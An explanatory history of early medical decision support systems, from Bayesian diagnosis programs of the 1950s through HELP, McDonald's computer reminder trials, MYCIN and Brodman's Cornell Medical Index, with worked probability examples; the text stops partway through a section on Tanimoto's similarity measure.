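# Computer-assisted medical decision systems from the 1950s to MYCIN and CASNET

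## What is a medical decision system, and what do its basic terms mean?

A medical decision support system is a computer program that uses data about a particular patient to give advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Researchers began working towards such programs in the 1950s. Most of the early ones were statistical. They used figures for how often each symptom occurs in each disease to calculate which disease a patient probably had. In the 1970s, several American groups worked with specialists to write down what the specialists knew, then built programs that applied this knowledge to new cases. The best known are MYCIN, from Stanford University, which gave advice on infections, and CASNET, from Rutgers University, which dealt with glaucoma, a group of eye diseases that can cause blindness. Neither came into routine use. Kulikowski (2019), one of CASNET's builders, writes in *Beginnings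 of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)* that most doctors were not ready to use such programs in practice, and that most of the programs ended up as teaching aids.

A decision support system uses a patient's own data to help with decisions about that patient. A textbook, by contrast, gives every reader the same information, and a hospital record system stores patient data and returns them unchanged. The help can be limited or extensive. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2021) lists six levels: alerting, interpreting, critiquing, assisting, diagnosing and managing. MEDIPHOR, a Stanford program that warned of dangerous drug combinations, is at the alerting end. MYCIN, which recommended drugs for a patient's infection, is close to the managing end.

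### One patient, four tasks

A hypothetical 60-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a fever and a cough that began four days ago. Her doctor has several tasks, and a program may help with one of them but be useless for the rest.

The doctor first collects data by asking about the cough, taking the patient's temperature and listening to her chest. Doctors disagree about what they see, however. *My Journey Through the Field of Medical Informatics* (Hasman, 2022) describes a study in which experienced readers compared pairs of chest X-rays to judge whether a patient's disease had changed. Two readers were likely to disagree on nearly a third of the pairs, and a single reader was likely to contradict himself on about a fifth. A program that uses such readings as input also inherits their errors. If the system is standalone, it has no link to the hospital's records, so somebody has to type in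 all the data.

The next step is diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms and then judging how likely each one is. Fever and cough, for example, fit influenza, bronchitis, pneumonia, tuberculosis and many other diseases. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis.

The doctor must also choose the next test. An X-ray, a blood count and a culture of the patient's sputum would each narrow the list of possible diagnoses, but tests cost money and take time, and some of them hurt. Hasman credits Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett, who worked in Boston in the 1960s, with treating the choice of test as a separate problem. Their method compared the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis now with the expected loss after one more test, and stopped when no remaining test would reduce that loss enough to justify doing it.

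The last step is treatment, which the diagnosis does not always settle. The woman may be allergic to penicillin, or her doctor may have to choose a drug two days before the laboratory identifies the bacterium. The doctor must then weigh the harm of each possible mistake as well as its probability. For this reason, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted used a different kind of analysis for treatment than for diagnosis in the 1959 article that launched much of this research.

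### Probability and Bayes' theorem

The statistical programs used two kinds of probability. A prior probability is how likely a disease is before one considers the patient's findings. A conditional probability is how likely one thing is given another, for example how likely a shadow on the X-ray is if the patient has pneumonia. Mathematicians write this as P(shadow | pneumonia), where the upright line means "given". The order matters because medical researchers usually measure P(shadow | pneumonia), by counting findings in patients whose disease is known, while a doctor who sees a shadow needs P(pneumonia | shadow).

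Bayes' theorem converts the one into the other. For a disease D and a finding F:

P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) ÷ ( P(D) × P(F | D) + P(not D) × P(F | not D) )

The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who have both the disease and the finding, and the bottom is the share of all patients who have the finding, whether or not they have the disease.

Suppose that of every 1,000 patients who come to the clinic with fever and a cough, 50 have pneumonia. The prior probability is then 0.05. Suppose too that the X-ray shows a shadow in 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and in 10 percent of those without it. (All of these figures are invented.) The woman's X-ray shows a shadow, and the theorem gives:

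P(pneumonia | shadow) = 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.32

Of the 50 patients with pneumonia, 45 have a shadow; of the 950 without it, 95 do. So only 45 of the 140 patients with shadows, or about 32 percent, have pneumonia, though many people guess a figure near 90 percent. On a hospital ward where the prior probability is 0.3, the same shadow would raise the figure to 79 percent. A program that uses one hospital's priors at another can therefore give wrong probabilities even when its arithmetic is correct.

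A probability is "prior" only relative to a particular piece of evidence. The 0.05 is prior to the X-ray but is already based on the fever and cough. Once the doctor has the X-ray result, 0.32 becomes the prior for the next finding. When the doctor is considering several diseases, the denominator has a term for each, and the usual form of the calculation assumes that the patient has exactly one of them.

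The difficulty starts with the second finding. Suppose the doctor hears crackling in the woman's lungs, which occurs in 60 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of the others. Applying the theorem again, starting from 0.32, gives 74 percent, but this assumes conditional independence, meaning that once one knows whether the patient has the disease, one finding gives no information about another. The assumption is doubtful here because heart failure can fill the lungs with fluid and so produce both the shadow and the crackling. If 40 percent of the patients who have a shadow but no pneumonia also have crackling lungs, the correct probability is about 42 percent, far lower than 74 percent.

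Programs used the independence assumption mainly because doing without it requires an impossible amount of data. Twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, and without the assumption a program needs a probability for practically every combination in every disease. With it, twenty probabilities per disease are enough. According to Hasman, most of the programs that used Bayes' theorem assumed independence. One was a University of Leeds program for abdominal pain, whose builders had the records of 600 patients from which to estimate all the probabilities.

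### Knowledge bases and rules

An expert system is a program that uses knowledge recorded from human specialists to reach specialist-level conclusions. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), MYCIN's builders added that people should be able to understand the program and easily add new knowledge to it. They also called MYCIN a consultation program, meaning one that asks the doctor questions about a case and then gives an opinion, as a specialist would.

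The two main parts of such a system are a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. Because the two are separate, a specialist can correct a medical fact or rule without rewriting the inference engine.

In MYCIN most of the knowledge took the form of production rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Two invented rules for the woman with the cough might run:

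- Rule 1: if the patient has a fever and the X-ray shows a shadow, conclude that there is evidence of pneumonia.
- Rule 2: if there is evidence of pneumonia and the patient has no allergy to penicillin, conclude that there is evidence for giving penicillin.

An inference engine can run through these rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the data. Once somebody enters the fever and the shadow, Rule 1 yields pneumonia, and Rule 2 can then apply. Backward chaining starts from a goal and works back through the rules to the data needed to settle it. If the goal is to decide about penicillin, Rule 2 requires evidence of pneumonia and Rule 1 requires a fever and a shadow, so the program prompts the doctor for those findings. The logic is equally valid both ways, as MYCIN's builders pointed out, but the program behaves differently. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which produces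 a consultation in which each question serves the current goal.

Rules of this kind are heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to work. MYCIN's builders gave the example of opening a safe: trying every combination will eventually work, while listening for the tumblers to drop is much faster but may fail. They believed that few medical problems have a guaranteed method of solution that is both practical and valid.

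### Cards, batches and terminals

A consultation needs a computer that answers while the doctor waits, and for most of the 1950s and 1960s computers did not work that way. Users punched their programs and data as holes in stiff cards and handed over the deck. Van Vleck (2025), in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS*, describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran these jobs. A smaller computer copied the cards onto magnetic tape, and the main computer read and ran one job at a time from the tape, then wrote the results to a second tape for printing. This method, called batch processing, kept an expensive machine busy. An IBM 7094 cost about $3.5 million and had a memory of 32,000 words, or roughly 150 kilobytes. But batch processing slowed users down. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, estimated that removing a single error from a program usually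 took several hours, if not a whole day.

Their remedy was time-sharing, in which many users reach one large computer from terminals, which at that time were electric typewriters. They compared it to a telephone exchange. A supervising program runs each user's work briefly and then moves on to the next, so that everyone gets a turn within about a fifth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. If ten people want service at once, each gets on average a tenth of the machine's speed, but someone typing short questions and answers would hardly notice the slowdown. The MIT group showed a version for four users in November 1961 and opened a limited service in May 1963.

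Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts acoustics firm that had moved into computing, worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a Hospital Computer Project that ran from 1962 to 1968, by BBN's account. Barnett and Hughes (1966), in *On the horizon*, presented it as the prototype for regional systems that would handle hospitals' routine data processing and records. According to *Celebrating 50 Years of Innovation*, a history by the hospital's Laboratory of Computer Science, the project used a PDP-1 computer with 16K of memory at BBN's offices, connected to Teletype terminals across the river in Boston by telegraph lines that carried ten words a second. Up to five people could use the computer at once. According to the Computer History Museum, it did this by moving one user's work out to a magnetic drum, turning to another's, and later bringing the first back. Communications were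 slow and sometimes failed, and only the laboratory's trained staff could operate the terminals.

Researchers developed the expert systems of the 1970s on improved time-sharing systems. In 1973 the US National Institutes of Health began funding SUMEX-AIM, a time-shared computer at Stanford that also served medical AI researchers at Rutgers, Pittsburgh and a group of Boston institutions. According to IBM's *Time-sharing*, time-sharing declined in the early 1980s, once microcomputers were cheap enough for individual use.

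### A timeline, 1954 to about 1990

*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates the start of the field's literature to the mid-1950s. Nearly all the programs that followed covered a narrow area of medicine. The main exception was INTERNIST-1. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* reports that the program's builders aimed from the beginning to cover all of general internal medicine, and that nobody had yet managed to adapt a narrow program for general use. In the list below, the dates for electrocardiogram programs come from Hasman, those for SUMEX-AIM and CASNET from Kulikowski, and those for MUMPS, COSTAR and DXplain from the Laboratory of Computer Science.

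| Date | System or event |
|---|---|
| 1954 | F. A. Nash describes in *The Lancet* an apparatus to help doctors with differential diagnosis. |
| 1957 | Hubert Pipberger begins work on computer analysis of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity; Cesar Caceres and colleagues follow in 1959. |
| 1959 | Ledley and Lusted publish their article on the reasoning behind medical diagnosis in *Science*. |
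| 1961 | Homer Warner and colleagues publish a mathematical method for diagnosing congenital heart disease. |
| 1962 | The Hospital Computer Project begins in Massachusetts. |
| 1967 | MUMPS, a programming language for hospital systems, comes into use at Massachusetts General Hospital. |
| 1968 | Gorry and Barnett report on a program that chooses the next test as well as the diagnosis. |
| 1969 | COSTAR, a computer record for outpatients, starts work at a Boston health plan. |
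| 1971 | Work on INTERNIST-1 begins at the University of Pittsburgh. |
| 1972 | Tim de Dombal's group at Leeds publishes results from its program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. |
| 1972 | Work on MYCIN begins at Stanford. |
| 1973 | SUMEX-AIM receives its funding; the Rutgers group shows a CASNET prototype to eye researchers. |
| 1976 | CASNET faces a test before a large audience of eye doctors; the Present Illness Program, from Tufts and MIT, appears in print. |
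| 1986 | Massachusetts General Hospital releases DXplain, with about 500 diseases; Quick Medical Reference (QMR) brings INTERNIST-1's knowledge to the microcomputer. |
| Late 1980s | Researchers build diagnostic programs on Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables and their direct dependencies with probabilities attached. |

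## How did hospital administration and patient monitoring lead to computer advice?

Hospitals in the United States first used computers widely for billing and patient accounts. Hammond (1987), in *Patient Management Systems*, quotes an observer who thought that Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, had forced almost every hospital to handle its finances by computer. Hospitals computerized medical data later and with more difficulty. Lindberg (1968), in *The Computer and Medical Care*, concluded that no hospital yet had a complete system for anything except "trivial billing functions".

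The hospital systems that began to give advice were the ones that held laboratory reports, drug orders and signals from the patient's body. To give advice, a program needs test results, and often the patient's drugs and earlier results, in a form that it can search. A bill is a poor basis for advice because it shows, for example, that the laboratory measured a patient's potassium but leaves out the result.

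### Laboratory reports and patient records

People who wanted computers in medicine often argued that doctors had too much to remember. In 1964, the inventor Vladimir Zworykin warned that hospital records and the medical literature were "far too large to be encompassed by the memory of any single man" (quoted in Greene and Lea, *Digital Futures Past*, 2019). Laboratories kept adding to this information. According to Hammond, the number of tests available and the number doctors ordered both grew exponentially in this period, and estimates put information handling at 25 to 39 percent of the total cost of health care.

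IBM had already seen a market here and held medical symposia at Poughkeepsie, New York, on June 15–17, 1959, and at Endicott, New York, on September 28–30, 1960. At the first, D. L. Thomsen of IBM attributed the company's interest to the widespread concern with medical records and to several years of work by mathematicians on biological problems. IBM's published proceedings include talks on welfare patients' records, the selection of astronauts, electrical activity in the brain and the inheritance of linked genes. Only a few speakers dealt with diagnosis. They included Cesar Caceres, who spoke in 1960 about computers as diagnostic aids in heart disease, and B. J. Davis, whose 1959 program for blood diseases used a classification method that began with a botanist's problem.

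Lindberg's group at the University of Missouri began with laboratory results and diagnoses because these were probably the easiest parts of a patient's record to capture. Collen (2006), in *Fifty Years in Medical Informatics*, recalls that the group started in 1964 with punched cards for laboratory results, expanded to a hospital-wide system in 1965, and by 1970 served several institutions in the state over telephone lines.

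What the doctor saw and heard was much harder to get into a computer. *A Computer-Based Medical Record* (Kiely, Juergens and colleagues, 1968) described two attempts at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. In the first, doctors filled in worksheets and clerks punched the contents onto cards. The doctors soon lost patience, errors and omissions multiplied, and the clinic abandoned the method. In the second, the clinic worked with the aerospace company Lockheed on a television screen that showed lists of phrases. The doctor picked phrases with a light-pen, a hand-held pointer whose position on the screen the computer could detect. Picking "chest pain" from a list of heart symptoms brought up further lists for its onset, location, severity and so on, until the choices made up a written history.

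The group prepared more than 600 of these displays, and each new one appeared in less than 0.3 seconds. Thirty-two internists tried the system after a 45-minute demonstration, and their response was generally favorable. The system was still far from a working record, because the storage drum had room for only two complete patient histories besides the displays. The doctor made all the judgments, which the computer stored, and Kiely and colleagues stressed that they were not trying to automate diagnosis.

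Lockheed's hospital work led to the Technicon Hospital Information System, which El Camino Hospital in Mountain View, California, installed in the early 1970s. It underwent more than 2,000 changes in the first year. Hammond reports that 66 percent of the hospital's doctors opposed the system in mid-1972, but that by the beginning of 1973 most of them favored it, except for the internists. Most earlier hospital projects had failed, which Hammond blames mainly on builders who underestimated how complex a hospital's information was and involved future users too little.

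### Data "volunteered" by the computer

Once a computer held a patient's results, it could do more than print them. In his 1968 book, Lindberg followed a chapter on data that clerks can collect with one called "Data Volunteered by the Computer", about what the machine itself can add to the record. That chapter starts with simple processing of ordinary hospital data and goes on to automatic interpretations, associations between findings, references to the literature and differential diagnosis, so diagnosis appears as one more product of stored data. But Lindberg admitted that no diagnostic program anywhere was so important to good care that a hospital needed an on-line computer to run it.

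Checking drug orders by computer was closer to everyday use. The Hospital Computer Project at Massachusetts General Hospital included a program that let doctors order drugs at a Teletype. It compared each order with preset limits on the dose, the length of treatment, the patient's age and the other drugs the patient was taking. If an order fell outside the limits, the program challenged or refused it, but the doctor could overrule the objection. The program also matched misspelled names by their sound. According to Lindberg, it worked well at a remote location and the hospital was gradually introducing it.

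Morris Collen's program at Kaiser Permanente, a prepaid health plan in California, gave advice about what to do next. Collen, a doctor with training in electrical engineering, started with health checkups because they seemed the easiest and safest place to use a computer. The examination was repetitive, and about 80 percent of the people who came had no significant abnormality. The system opened in Oakland in 1962. People went from one testing station to the next while their results went onto punched cards, and an IBM 1440 computer then printed a summary for the doctor. Simple rules of the form "if this abnormality is present, then do this test" produced a list of follow-up tests. The summary also suggested diagnoses.

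Collen's group used likelihood ratios for the diagnoses. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who do not. In the pneumonia example above, the X-ray shadow has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Collen explains that his group did not always know the prior probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. The ratio can be calculated without them, but it cannot give the probability of a disease on its own.

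In *Routine vs. Priority Procedures* (Collen, Castle and colleagues), a discussion among four doctors, Collen gave more details. The questionnaires had about 600 medical questions. The laboratory handled 100 to 120 people a day, each for two to three hours, and the printed summary marked abnormal results with asterisks. The tests cost about $22 a person, compared with $100 or more when done in the usual way. But when another doctor asked for evidence that regular checkups lengthened life or reduced disability, Collen replied that there was none, and he agreed that his health plan was working on faith. Homer Warner, who ran a similar program for patients entering a hospital in Salt Lake City, thought this too pessimistic because doctors could already reduce some known risks of heart disease if they found them early, though neither man had evidence from a trial to settle the matter.

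### Electrocardiograms and bedside signals

Other researchers began working on computer advice by analyzing the signals that instruments record from patients. The electrocardiogram looked like an ideal place to begin, because doctors already read it by a fairly explicit method. Hammond shared an office at Duke University with two young cardiologists who spent much of the day measuring the height and duration of each wave on paper tracings. They then applied a set of rules to the measurements. To follow the same method, a computer has to turn the changing voltage into a series of numbers, find the waves in each heartbeat, measure them and apply the rules.

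Hammond, an engineer, expected this to be almost trivial. The rules were manageable, but finding the waves was hard. Electrical noise obscured them, the baseline of the tracing drifted, some hearts beat irregularly, and the normal pattern varied from person to person. People could recognize the shapes at a glance, but researchers struggled to define them for a program.

Besides Caceres and Hubert Pipberger, early workers on the problem included Ralph Smith at the Mayo Clinic and Ray Bonner at IBM, according to van Bemmel (2011), in *People and Ideas in Medical Informatics*. Van Bemmel worked in the Netherlands on a harder version, monitoring a child's heartbeat during birth. The child's signal may measure only a few microvolts, while the mother's is at least a thousand times stronger. His group had to separate the two signals and built its first digital monitor by hand from transistors.

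A bedside monitor produces far more numbers than a nurse can read, so somebody has to decide in advance which of them should set off an alarm. That decision is already a very simple piece of medical advice. At LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, where Warner worked, a computer directly monitored 31 beds in the intensive care and coronary care units by 1978. When the computer reached certain conclusions, it turned on a red light on the monitoring panel, and a nurse or doctor who pressed the light saw a message explaining the alert. In *First the Electrocardiogram* (1978), Warner called electrocardiography the "proving ground" for many basic ideas of computer decision-making in medicine.

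### HELP and the stored rule

Warner's group applied these ideas more generally in HELP (Health Evaluation through Logical Processing). Gardner, Pryor and Warner (1999), in *The HELP hospital information system*, write that it began operating in 1967, serving a heart catheterization laboratory and an intensive care unit for patients recovering from open-heart surgery. At first the group had separate programs for separate departments. Pryor, Gardner and colleagues (1983), in *The HELP System*, explain that the group came to see combining the programs' results as more valuable than any one program, so from about 1970 it moved them all to a common database. In 1975 the group began developing a language for writing medical decisions. By 1978 every nursing division had terminals.

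HELP's designers expected that doctors would rarely type data into a computer, so the system took its data from instruments, technicians, nurses, pharmacists and the patients themselves. They also judged that the most common error in medical decisions is failing to consider the right decision. A program that waits for a question cannot help a doctor who has not thought to ask it, so HELP ran its rules whenever relevant data arrived, which is forward chaining. Warner also kept the rules separate from the program that ran them, much as the builders of expert systems separated the knowledge base from the inference engine. A doctor took responsibility for the logic of each decision.

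*Development of a Computerized Laboratory Alerting System* (Bradshaw, Gardner and Pryor, 1989) includes a rule that illustrates the process. The rule comes from a later set of laboratory alerts, but new results triggered rules in the same way in the 1970s system. It detects metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the body, which shows up as a low carbon dioxide value in the blood. Suppose a patient's value is 16.

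1. A laboratory technician enters the result and verifies it.
2. The laboratory computer sends the result to HELP, which stores it in the patient's file.
3. HELP checks whether any rule uses this kind of result. The acidosis rule starts whenever carbon dioxide is below 18, so HELP runs it.
4. The rule retrieves another value from the file, the patient's blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail.
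5. If urea nitrogen is below 50, or the file has no value for it, a carbon dioxide value below 18 is enough to conclude that the patient has acidosis. If urea nitrogen is above 50, carbon dioxide must be below 15. A patient with a urea nitrogen of 30 would therefore set off an alert, and one with a urea nitrogen of 60 would not.
6. HELP puts the two values into a message, stores it in the file and sends it to the terminals at the nursing station and the one nearest the patient.
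7. A nurse or doctor reads the message and decides what to do.

The last step, getting staff to read the alerts, worked poorly. Staff had to notice a room number in the corner of a screen, choose a menu option and type the number in. In the spring of 1987 they opened only 41 percent of the alerts, after an average of 38.7 hours, although every alert concerned a life-threatening condition. On one ward the group then installed a yellow light that flashed until somebody read the message. The average delay there fell from 28 hours to about six minutes, and staff opened every alert. Elsewhere in the hospital, the group changed the program so that anyone looking up a patient's laboratory results saw the unread alerts first, and the average delay fell from 64.6 hours to 3.6. These were before-and-after comparisons, but the differences are large enough to leave little doubt that the way alerts were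 delivered mattered, though we can't tell from them whether the patients did better.

Other rules depended on data from several departments. Warner gave the example of patients who receive potassium both by mouth and intravenously, and may get too much. HELP added up the daily dose from the pharmacy's entries. If the total was at least 60 milliequivalents, it looked for a blood potassium result from the past 24 hours. If there was none, and the previous day's value had been above 4, it advised the pharmacist that the patient should have daily tests. The rule needed both pharmacy and laboratory records, so it depended on the common database.

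Pryor and colleagues published figures for the pharmacy alerts from July 1981 to June 1982. In an average month HELP checked the drugs of 2,684 patients and produced alerts for 227 of them, or about 8 percent. It classed 49 of the alerts as life-threatening, and doctors acted on 94 percent of those. The builders concluded that the program gave substantial help to about 50 patients a month. There was no comparison group, so the figures don't show how many of the errors a pharmacist or nurse would have caught anyway.

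HELP also calculated probabilities. Patients answered a questionnaire on admission, and one set of rules used their answers to estimate the chance of a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The prior probability was 1.4 percent. Of patients with the hernia, 57 percent had pain that milk or antacids relieved, compared with 12 percent of other patients, so a "yes" to that question raises the probability to about 6 percent. A "yes" to burning pain in the chest or abdomen then raises it to 28 percent, and a "yes" to chest pain that eating or drinking makes worse raises it to 78 percent. The three answers may well describe the same pain, in which case they are not conditionally independent and the final figure is too high. The builders knew of this problem and tried to choose independent findings.

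The database could also supply the figures for such calculations. Researchers could use a search program, STRATO, to select groups of past patients, such as those with and without a disease, and count how often each finding occurred in each group. HELP's records were therefore a source of medical knowledge as well as patient data, and Warner thought this might prove to be the system's most valuable feature.

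### McDonald's trials of computer reminders

Clement McDonald of the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis tested whether advice from a computer record changed what doctors did. He reported a trial in an outpatient clinic in *Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976). The record system held 390 rules he had drawn from the medical literature. Some suggested asking about a symptom or looking for a physical sign, others suggested a test, and the rest suggested starting or changing a treatment. For example, if a patient was taking a diuretic, which can disturb the body's potassium, the program reminded the doctor to check the potassium level. The doctors read the reminders on a printed report and on the form they filled in at each visit, without using a computer themselves.

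The trial used a crossover design. One group of doctors in training received reminders for about two months while a second group worked without them, and then the groups switched. Because this compares the same doctors with and without reminders, a difference in skill between the groups cannot explain the result. Tang reports in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* that the doctors carried out the suggested actions about twice as often when they had the reminders. This was true of all three kinds of suggestion and of doctors at every level of training. McDonald concluded that the doctors had missed these things because of limited human attention, not ignorance.

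He published a second trial in the same year, this time randomized and set in a diabetes clinic. McDonald (1976), in *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events*, gives the proportion of events to which doctors responded:

| Event in the patient's record | With reminder | Without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A test needed to control a drug is overdue | 36% | 11% |
| An abnormal result calls for a change of treatment | 28% | 13% |
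| The most clinically significant of these abnormal results | 47% | 4% |

The effect is large, and largest for the most important events, but doctors with reminders still did nothing about more than half of the events in every row. Some may have had good reasons, since a rule based on a few items in a record can easily miss something the doctor knows. The trial measured only the doctors' actions, not their patients' health.

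In a later experiment, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe added references to medical articles to some of the reminders and kept copies of the articles nearby (*Physician response to computer reminders*, 1980). Doctors responded no more often than they did to plain reminders, and they read none of the articles. This fits McDonald's explanation that doctors already accepted most of the advice and only needed to see it at the right moment, although busy doctors might have ignored the articles anyway. McDonald's group then ran a two-year randomized trial with 1,490 rules, reported in *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984).

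### Did computer advice have administrative origins?

Hospital administration, in the sense of billing, did not lead to computer advice. The clearest case is HELP, which handled medical data for more than ten years before it handled the hospital's business. LDS Hospital moved its administrative work onto the system only between October 1980 and August 1981, when it was replacing the old computers anyway. In *2005 Interview of Homer R. Warner, Sr* (2015), the National Library of Medicine describes decision support as HELP's continuing focus and the benefits of automation as a byproduct.

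The claim is much stronger for medical records and laboratory reports. McDonald's reminders came directly from a computer record, and the drug checks at Massachusetts General came from a system for entering orders. Collen's rules worked on results that his testing stations had to collect and print anyway. In all three, the program already had the data, so adding a simple rule took little work. But storing data did not by itself lead to advice. The Mayo Clinic's screens captured a detailed history but gave no advice, because their builders wanted only a better record.

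HELP grew out of work on both diagnosis and patient monitoring. Pryor and colleagues trace it to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Warner's group began using computers to diagnose congenital heart disease. The group turned to monitoring and laboratory data only later. HELP's probability calculations continued the earlier work on diagnosis, while its alerts depended on the flow of data from the wards.

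The consultation programs had a largely separate origin. MYCIN had some connection with hospital data through the drug monitor MEDIPHOR, but it was a standalone system, and its builders' main problem was how to represent a specialist's knowledge. An earlier project at Duke University shows how different that problem was from keeping records. Duke worked with IBM for more than two years on a program that would take a doctor's description of a patient's history, physical findings and laboratory results and return a diagnosis and a treatment. Before the official demonstration, a few doctors tried it on easy cases such as influenza and pneumonia, but after an hour of questions and answers it was no nearer to a conclusion. Duke canceled the demonstration. Hammond explains that the program did not cover the more common diseases because the medical literature did not define them well.

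That program lacked an adequate account of how findings relate to diseases, so a better record system would not have fixed it. Ledley and Lusted had taken up that problem in 1959, about eleven years before Warner's group gave its programs a common database.

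## How did researchers of the 1950s turn diagnosis into a calculation?

In May 1959 Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell, and his colleagues published a program that scored patients' answers to a health questionnaire. In mid-June B. J. Davis, a blood specialist at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, told IBM's first medical symposium how a computer had sorted blood diseases into groups. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted's article appeared in *Science* on July 3. Brodman and Davis started with patient data and looked for a calculation that would give sensible answers, while Ledley and Lusted started with diagnostic reasoning and worked out what data it would need.

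### Brodman's questionnaire

Brodman's program grew out of a paper form, the Cornell Medical Index. Brodman and a handful of colleagues began developing it in 1947, according to Johns Hopkins History of Medicine's summary of an article by the historian Andrew Lea. Brodman described it as a four-page sheet in informal language, for anyone who could read simple English. Its 195 yes-or-no questions were close to those a doctor asks in a thorough interview, and many dealt with psychological problems. Outpatients at New York Hospital spent about 15 minutes on it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Interpretive Crafts* (2024) reports that the form eventually reached hundreds of thousands of patients and doctors.

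Brodman wanted a form that would collect a medical history without using any of the doctor's time. The form also suited a computer, because every patient answered the same questions in the same words, and a clerk could turn the answers into a row of ones and zeros. Lea writes that the form "flattened the narratively rich experiences of the patient".

By 1951 Brodman's group had found that a doctor who saw only the completed form could often predict which diseases the hospital would find. A machine might be able to do the same with the form's 195 answers. In *Interpretation of Symptoms with a Data-Processing Machine*, Brodman, van Woerkom and colleagues (1959) programmed an ordinary electronic computer to draw conclusions from symptoms. They set out to refute the common view that this skill was largely intuitive and that nobody could fully define it.

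Van Woerkom and colleagues (1961) based the method on the records of 5,929 consecutive white adults, 2,718 men and 3,211 women, who entered the outpatient departments of New York Hospital in the 18 months from July 1948. For each patient they had the form, the age and sex, and the diagnoses that hospital doctors had made after a full history, an examination and laboratory tests. The researchers chose the 60 diseases diagnosed most often in men and the 60 diagnosed most often in women.

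The program then needed a measure of how much each answer counted as evidence for each disease. Cook (1987), describing a later version in *Computer Aided Evaluation of Early Neoplasms*, explains that Brodman compared how often a symptom occurs in patients with the disease and how often it occurs in patients generally. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of patients with a stomach ulcer report pain that food relieves, against 10 percent of all outpatients. A "yes" to that question is good evidence for an ulcer and should get a large weight. If 40 percent of ulcer patients sleep badly, and so do 38 percent of all outpatients, a "yes" about poor sleep should get almost no weight.

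Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, call the general procedure weight summation. The program adds up the patient's weights for each disease and divides the total by the highest total possible for that disease. In the usual version, it selects the disease with the highest ratio. Brodman's program could put a patient in several disease categories, in one, or in none, which suits outpatients better, since many have more than one disease and some have none of the listed ones. But like the independence assumption, simple addition gives too much weight to answers that overlap.

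To test the method, the group used 2,745 other patients, again consecutive white adults, who came to the hospital during 1956. Rogers and colleagues, who reviewed 58 tested systems in the hope of helping medical corpsmen on submarines, complain that many later studies measured accuracy on the same patients who had supplied the figures. Any statistical method picks up accidents of the group it comes from as well as real patterns, so it does better on that group than on others. In two studies of psychiatric diagnosis, accuracy fell when researchers tried the program on new patients from the same population, and it fell further with patients from a different population. Brodman's group had tested their method on new patients after seven years of change at the hospital, but they had not tried it at another hospital or on patients who were not white.

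The clearest accuracy figures are for the Medical Data Screen, a version for 100 diseases that Brodman and van Woerkom published in 1966. According to Cook, it identified up to 81 percent of the common diseases, and 68 percent of any diseases, that experienced internists had diagnosed in their office practice. That is a good result for a program that worked only from a patient's own answers, but the figures mean little without the number of false alarms. A program that listed all 100 diseases for every patient would score 100 percent. Because the internists' diagnoses were the standard, the program also got no credit for finding a disease they had missed, even though Brodman hoped to find illnesses that patients had not mentioned and doctors had not noticed.

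An editorial note printed with Brodman's 1959 paper raised two further problems. The first was that a machine taught by doctors will repeat their errors. The second was that errors differ in kind. One reviewer pointed out that failing to diagnose flat feet is a different sort of mistake from wrongly reporting inactive tuberculosis. A percentage of correct diagnoses counts the two equally. Brodman and van Woerkom conceded much of this in 1966, when they wrote that their method rated neither the importance of the diseases it found nor the risk of missing others, and that doctors should use it only as an aid.

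Few later programs covered as much of medicine as Brodman's. Of the 58 systems that Rogers and colleagues reviewed, only his and one other tried to diagnose a wide range of diseases.

### Tanimoto's similarity measure and the blood diseases

Brodman's method depended on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Davis wanted to see what a computer would find without them.

The British doctor F. A. Nash made a kind of slide rule with cardboard strips that stood for symptoms and signs. A doctor lined up the strips for a patient's findings and read off the diseases that fitted. *A Survey of Medical Diagnostic Software* reports that the device covered 82 signs and symptoms and 337 diseases. Greene and Lea describe how doctors at Cornell and Mount Sinai, working with IBM engineers, replaced the strips with punched cards for blood diseases. The cards held details from the patient's history, physical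 examination, blood smear and bone marrow. The group then moved to an IBM 704 computer, which Davis argued could work from "raw data" instead of textbooks.

The method came from Taffee Tanimoto, a mathematician at IBM. His colleague R. G. Loomis, who spoke in his place at the 1959 symposium, described its origin in IBM's proceedings. Statisticians can analyze measurements with standard methods such as regression. But David Rogers, a botanist at the New York Botanical Garden, had to classify plants by qualities, such as whether a leaf is hairy, and one can't usefully average hairiness with petal color. He took the problem to Tanimoto, who realized that it also arose in medicine, the social sciences and information retrieval, and looked for a general measure of how similar two descriptions are.

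Tanimoto's measure divides the number of features that two cases share by the number of features that at least one of them has:

similarity(A, B) = features in both A and B ÷ features in A or B or both

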